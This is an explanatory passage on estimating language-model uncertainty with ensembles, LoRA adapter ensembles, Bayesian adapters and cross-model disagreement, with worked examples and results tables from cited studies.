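The first sum is the average entropy of the members, and the second measures how far their predictions are from the ensemble's. KL divergence is never negative, so the entropy of the average is at least the average of the entropies. The difference measures disagreement and is zero only when all the members give the same distribution. Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, use this difference to estimate how much of an ensemble's uncertainty comes from not knowing which weights are right.

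The table gives an example with three models and two possible answers.

| Model | Probability of the first answer | Entropy (nats) | KL divergence from the ensemble (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean of the three | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

The ensemble gives the first answer a probability of 0.68, so its entropy is 0.62 nats. The three models' mean entropy accounts for 0.34 of this, and their disagreement accounts for the other 0.28. If each model had given the first answer a probability of 0.68, the ensemble's entropy would have been the same, but none of it would have come from disagreement.

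Averaging also lowers confidence. The three models' confidences in the answers they select are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, which average 0.88, but the ensemble's confidence is 0.68. Neither an ensemble's confidence nor its NLL can exceed the average for its members. In the example, the ensemble's NLL is 0.38 and the members' average is 0.59 if the first answer is right. If the second is right, they are 1.15 and 1.84.

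There is no such guarantee for calibration, because averaging can leave an ensemble underconfident. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) reports an example in image classification. Averaging 16 members raised accuracy from 79.6% to 82.5%, but ECE worsened from 0.014 to 0.035 because the ensemble's accuracy exceeded its confidence.

### Distorted images and unfamiliar text

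In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared ensembles with other methods as inputs moved further from the training data. They tested image classifiers on 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Each ensemble had ten networks trained from different random starting weights. The other methods included temperature scaling and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Leaving dropout on at test time and averaging several passes imitates an ensemble but requires training only one network.

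Accuracy and calibration worsened under every method as the distortions became stronger. Temperature scaling kept ECE low on slightly distorted images, but ECE rose considerably on heavily distorted ones. Ensembles had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy on the heavily distorted images, and five members gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not give a similar improvement, so the ensembles' greater total size doesn't explain the result. On a dataset of online advertisements with randomly altered categories, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

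The ensembles are more accurate because their members make different mistakes, some of which cancel out when their probabilities are averaged. Higher entropy doesn't explain the improvement, since sharpening the averaged probabilities would lower their entropy without changing the most probable answers.

Ovadia and colleagues also tested text, training small recurrent networks, an older design, to sort messages from ten online discussion groups and then giving them messages from ten other groups. Only the ensembles had consistently higher entropy on the new messages than on familiar ones, while temperature scaling barely raised it. None of the ten labels was right for the new messages, so the experiment could test whether the networks became uncertain about unfamiliar text but not whether they could classify it correctly.

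### Several adapters on one model

Ensembles of complete language models are expensive to train and store. LoRA makes them cheaper by leaving the base model's weights W₀ fixed and training only an adapter, a pair of small matrices whose product is added to W₀:

W_m = W₀ + α B_m A_m

Here α is a fixed scaling factor. If W₀ has 5,120 rows and columns and the matrices have an inner dimension of 8, an adapter has about 82,000 numbers to train, compared with 26 million in W₀. To build an ensemble, the developer trains several adapters from different random starting values, with the training examples in different orders.

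Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used this method on LLaMA-13B. The base model takes up 25 gigabytes, while each adapter takes up only 30 megabytes. They trained five adapters for 20 passes over each of six multiple-choice datasets. The ensembles were usually more accurate and better calibrated than their average member, while dropout gave only marginal improvements. The table shows the ensembles' results on new questions.

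| Dataset | Training questions | Accuracy | ECE | NLL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,741 | 83% | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 85% | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,249 | 86% | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 69% | 0.19 | 1.46 |
| MMLU social sciences | 397 | 60% | 0.28 | 2.72 |
| MMLU STEM | 411 | 41% | 0.40 | 4.04 |

Giving each of four options a probability of 0.25 would produce an NLL of 1.39 nats. The last three ensembles did worse than this even though they were right far more often than chance, so they must have assigned very high probability to many wrong answers. On several datasets, NLL rose steeply during training, and averaging alone did not prevent this. Very strong weight decay on the B matrices prevented the rise but usually reduced accuracy somewhat. Combining weight decay with averaging gave the lowest NLL.

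Other regularisers can remove the benefit of averaging an ensemble. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, strong KL penalties and early stopping sometimes did this, because they kept every member close to the base model and therefore to the other members.

### Confident errors over training and on other subjects

Balabanov and Linander trained ensembles of five Mistral-7B adapters for ten passes through the training data. On CommonsenseQA, the members' loss on new questions started rising after a few passes. Their accuracy hardly fell but their expected calibration error increased, so they were becoming more confident in wrong answers. The ensemble's loss rose much less, because the members were often confident in different answers. On the two MMLU datasets, which had only a few hundred training questions, the ensemble was no better than a single member.

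The CommonsenseQA ensemble also answered questions from MMLU. Entropy and disagreement were generally higher on these questions than on CommonsenseQA, but the ranges overlapped considerably. With further training, the ensemble's entropy on social science questions fell, including on questions it got wrong. An ensemble can have low entropy only if its members all assign high probability to the same answer, so in these cases the members had learned to give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

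Disagreement is also an unreliable sign that a subject is new to the models. An ensemble trained on STEM questions disagreed more about STEM questions it had not seen than about questions on social science or common sense. Balabanov and Linander suggest that STEM questions are harder for the model to learn, even with training.

Wang and colleagues ran similar tests, training on CommonsenseQA and testing on MMLU, or training on some MMLU subjects and testing on others. Averaging improved NLL and ECE on the unfamiliar subjects, but it did not stop the models from forgetting some of what they needed for MMLU during training on CommonsenseQA.

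### Bayesian adapters

A Bayesian adapter replaces separately trained adapters with a probability distribution over one adapter's weights. The developer draws several sets of weights from the distribution and averages their predictions. BLoB learns a mean and a variance for each weight in the A matrices during training. The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained adapter and fits a normal distribution around its weights. This distribution is wider in directions where changing the weights has little effect on the loss.

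In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) learn a distribution over smaller matrices that generate both parts of the adapter. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on OpenBookQA and compared their method with others on new OpenBookQA questions, the two ARC datasets and four MMLU subjects (computer science, engineering, law and health). The table gives the average result for each group of tests.

| Method | ECE, OpenBookQA | ECE, ARC | ECE, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU |
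|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.098 | 0.190 | 0.355 | 42.2% |
| Checkpoint ensemble | 0.047 | 0.149 | 0.307 | 41.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.079 | 0.182 | 43.3% |
| Laplace approximation | 0.035 | 0.043 | 0.172 | 42.7% |
| BLoB | 0.038 | 0.075 | 0.192 | 42.9% |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.057 | 0.067 | 0.152 | 43.1% |

Bayesian-LoRA more than halved the ordinary adapter's expected calibration error (ECE) on the MMLU subjects, but temperature scaling reduced it nearly as much. Under every method, ECE was at least 2.5 times as high on MMLU as on OpenBookQA. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that all the methods it compares had worse calibration on undergraduate chemistry and physics than under a milder shift.

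Accuracy on MMLU varied by less than two points. Even temperature scaling, which can't change a model's most probable answers, appears to improve accuracy by 1.1 points. Differences of this size may therefore reflect variation between training runs, and the table gives no good evidence that Bayesian adapters prevent errors. The checkpoint ensemble averages stages of a single training run, so its small effect on MMLU fits the idea that an ensemble needs members that make different mistakes.

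*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* casts doubt on this kind of test, because accuracy on these datasets depends mostly on what the base model already knows. Its experiments used newer Qwen3 models and ten sets of weights per prediction. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling performed about as well as the Bayesian methods. On Winogrande, a set of common-sense questions, Bayesian methods gave better-calibrated probabilities than ordinary adapters when trained on few examples, but the advantage disappeared as the training set grew.

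The benchmark also tests changed inputs. The researchers added noise to medical images and asked a model questions about them. Accuracy fell sharply under every method. Ordinary adapters kept low entropy on the questions they got wrong, while most Bayesian methods had much higher entropy, and temperature scaling was again competitive. The comparison covers only wrong answers, so it can't show whether entropy distinguished them from right ones.

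Ensembles and Bayesian adapters also take longer to answer, because each prediction requires several passes through the network. Lin and colleagues measured that three separately trained adapters take about three times as long as one to train and to answer. With four sets of weights, Bayesian-LoRA takes 1.2 times as long to train and 2.8 times as long to answer, while BLoB takes 1.1 and 6.3 times as long. Memory is less of a problem, since the base model is loaded only once. In Mühlematter and colleagues' tests, 16 adapters on one image model needed a ninth of the memory of 16 complete networks when making predictions.

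### Repeated samples and other models

A user can also sample several answers from one model and check whether they agree. But every sample comes from the same distribution, so this measures only that model's entropy, not disagreement between models. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.98, there is an 82% chance that ten samples will all give that answer. A thousand samples would estimate the 0.98 more precisely but wouldn't show that the answer is wrong.

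Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, address this by comparing a model's answers with those of other models. Their method, developed mainly at MIT and presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, needs only the text of the answers. It gives each pair of answers a similarity score s and computes three quantities:

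Own variation = 1 − average s between the model's own answers

Total uncertainty = 1 − average s between the model's answers and the other models' answers

Disagreement = total uncertainty − own variation

Suppose s is 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. If a model always answers "Lyon" and one of four other models agrees with it, its own variation is 0, and total uncertainty and disagreement are both 0.75. Unlike the entropy difference, this measure of disagreement can be negative. For example, if a model answers "Paris" 60% of the time and "Lyon" 40%, its own variation is 0.48. If the other models always answer "Paris", total uncertainty is 0.40, so disagreement is −0.08.

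Hamidieh and colleagues tested the method on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, using 100 questions from each of ten tasks. They compared total uncertainty, calculated from two answers from each of the five models, with own variation, calculated from ten answers from one model. Over all tasks, total uncertainty raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.75. The largest improvement, from 0.58 to 0.73, was on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Improvements on translation and conversational questions were nearly as large but less certain, because each model got only three to nine of the 100 questions wrong.

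The method was most useful for confident errors. Among the 5% of answers with the least variation, the models disagreed clearly more on wrong answers than on right ones. Taking more samples from the same model helped less than using other models. On TriviaQA, increasing the number of samples from 5 to 20 raised the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.06, to between 0.71 and 0.84, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.84 to 0.93. The advantage was smaller in the main results for the same dataset, where the average AUROC was 0.77 for a model's own variation and 0.82 for total uncertainty.

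Total uncertainty also did better for two larger commercial models on SimpleQA. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to chance.

Disagreement between models is a poor guide when a question has many good answers or the other models are weaker. In summarisation, where different summaries can all be right, disagreement alone had an AUROC of only 0.53. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the five models, and comparing it with the others lowered its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63. But weaker models can still help. On TriviaQA, comparison with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters improved the AUROC even for Qwen2.5-32B.

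The method takes longer than sampling from one model when both run on a single GPU, because it has to load five models in turn. Hamidieh and colleagues measured 392 seconds for two answers from each of the five models, compared with 244 seconds for ten answers from one model. With a GPU for each model, the method took about 78 seconds, although extra GPUs would also speed up sampling from a single model.

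### Errors that models share

Averaging and comparison both depend on models making different mistakes. Suppose five models each get 20% of two-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 6% of questions, and the models usually disagree when one of them makes a mistake. If they all make the same errors, the majority is wrong on 20% of questions and the models never disagree.

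Adapters on one base model are likely to share some errors, because they start with the same knowledge and usually train on the same examples. The confident mistakes that Balabanov and Linander found on social science questions are one example. Hamidieh and colleagues also tried replacing the other developers' models with copies of the original model whose weights they had altered with random noise, but these copies improved the AUROC less. In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says that models from different companies worked better than the more complex approaches the researchers tried.

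Models from different companies can still share errors, since their training data probably overlap. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, total uncertainty raised the average AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.56. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gain to the variety of valid answers, but the models may also have learned some of the same misconceptions.

Some input shifts could also cause models to make the same mistake. Given a false passage like those in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, for example, several models might all repeat its claim. Hamidieh and colleagues did not compare original questions with altered ones, so their results don't show how well disagreement between models would detect errors caused by such a change.
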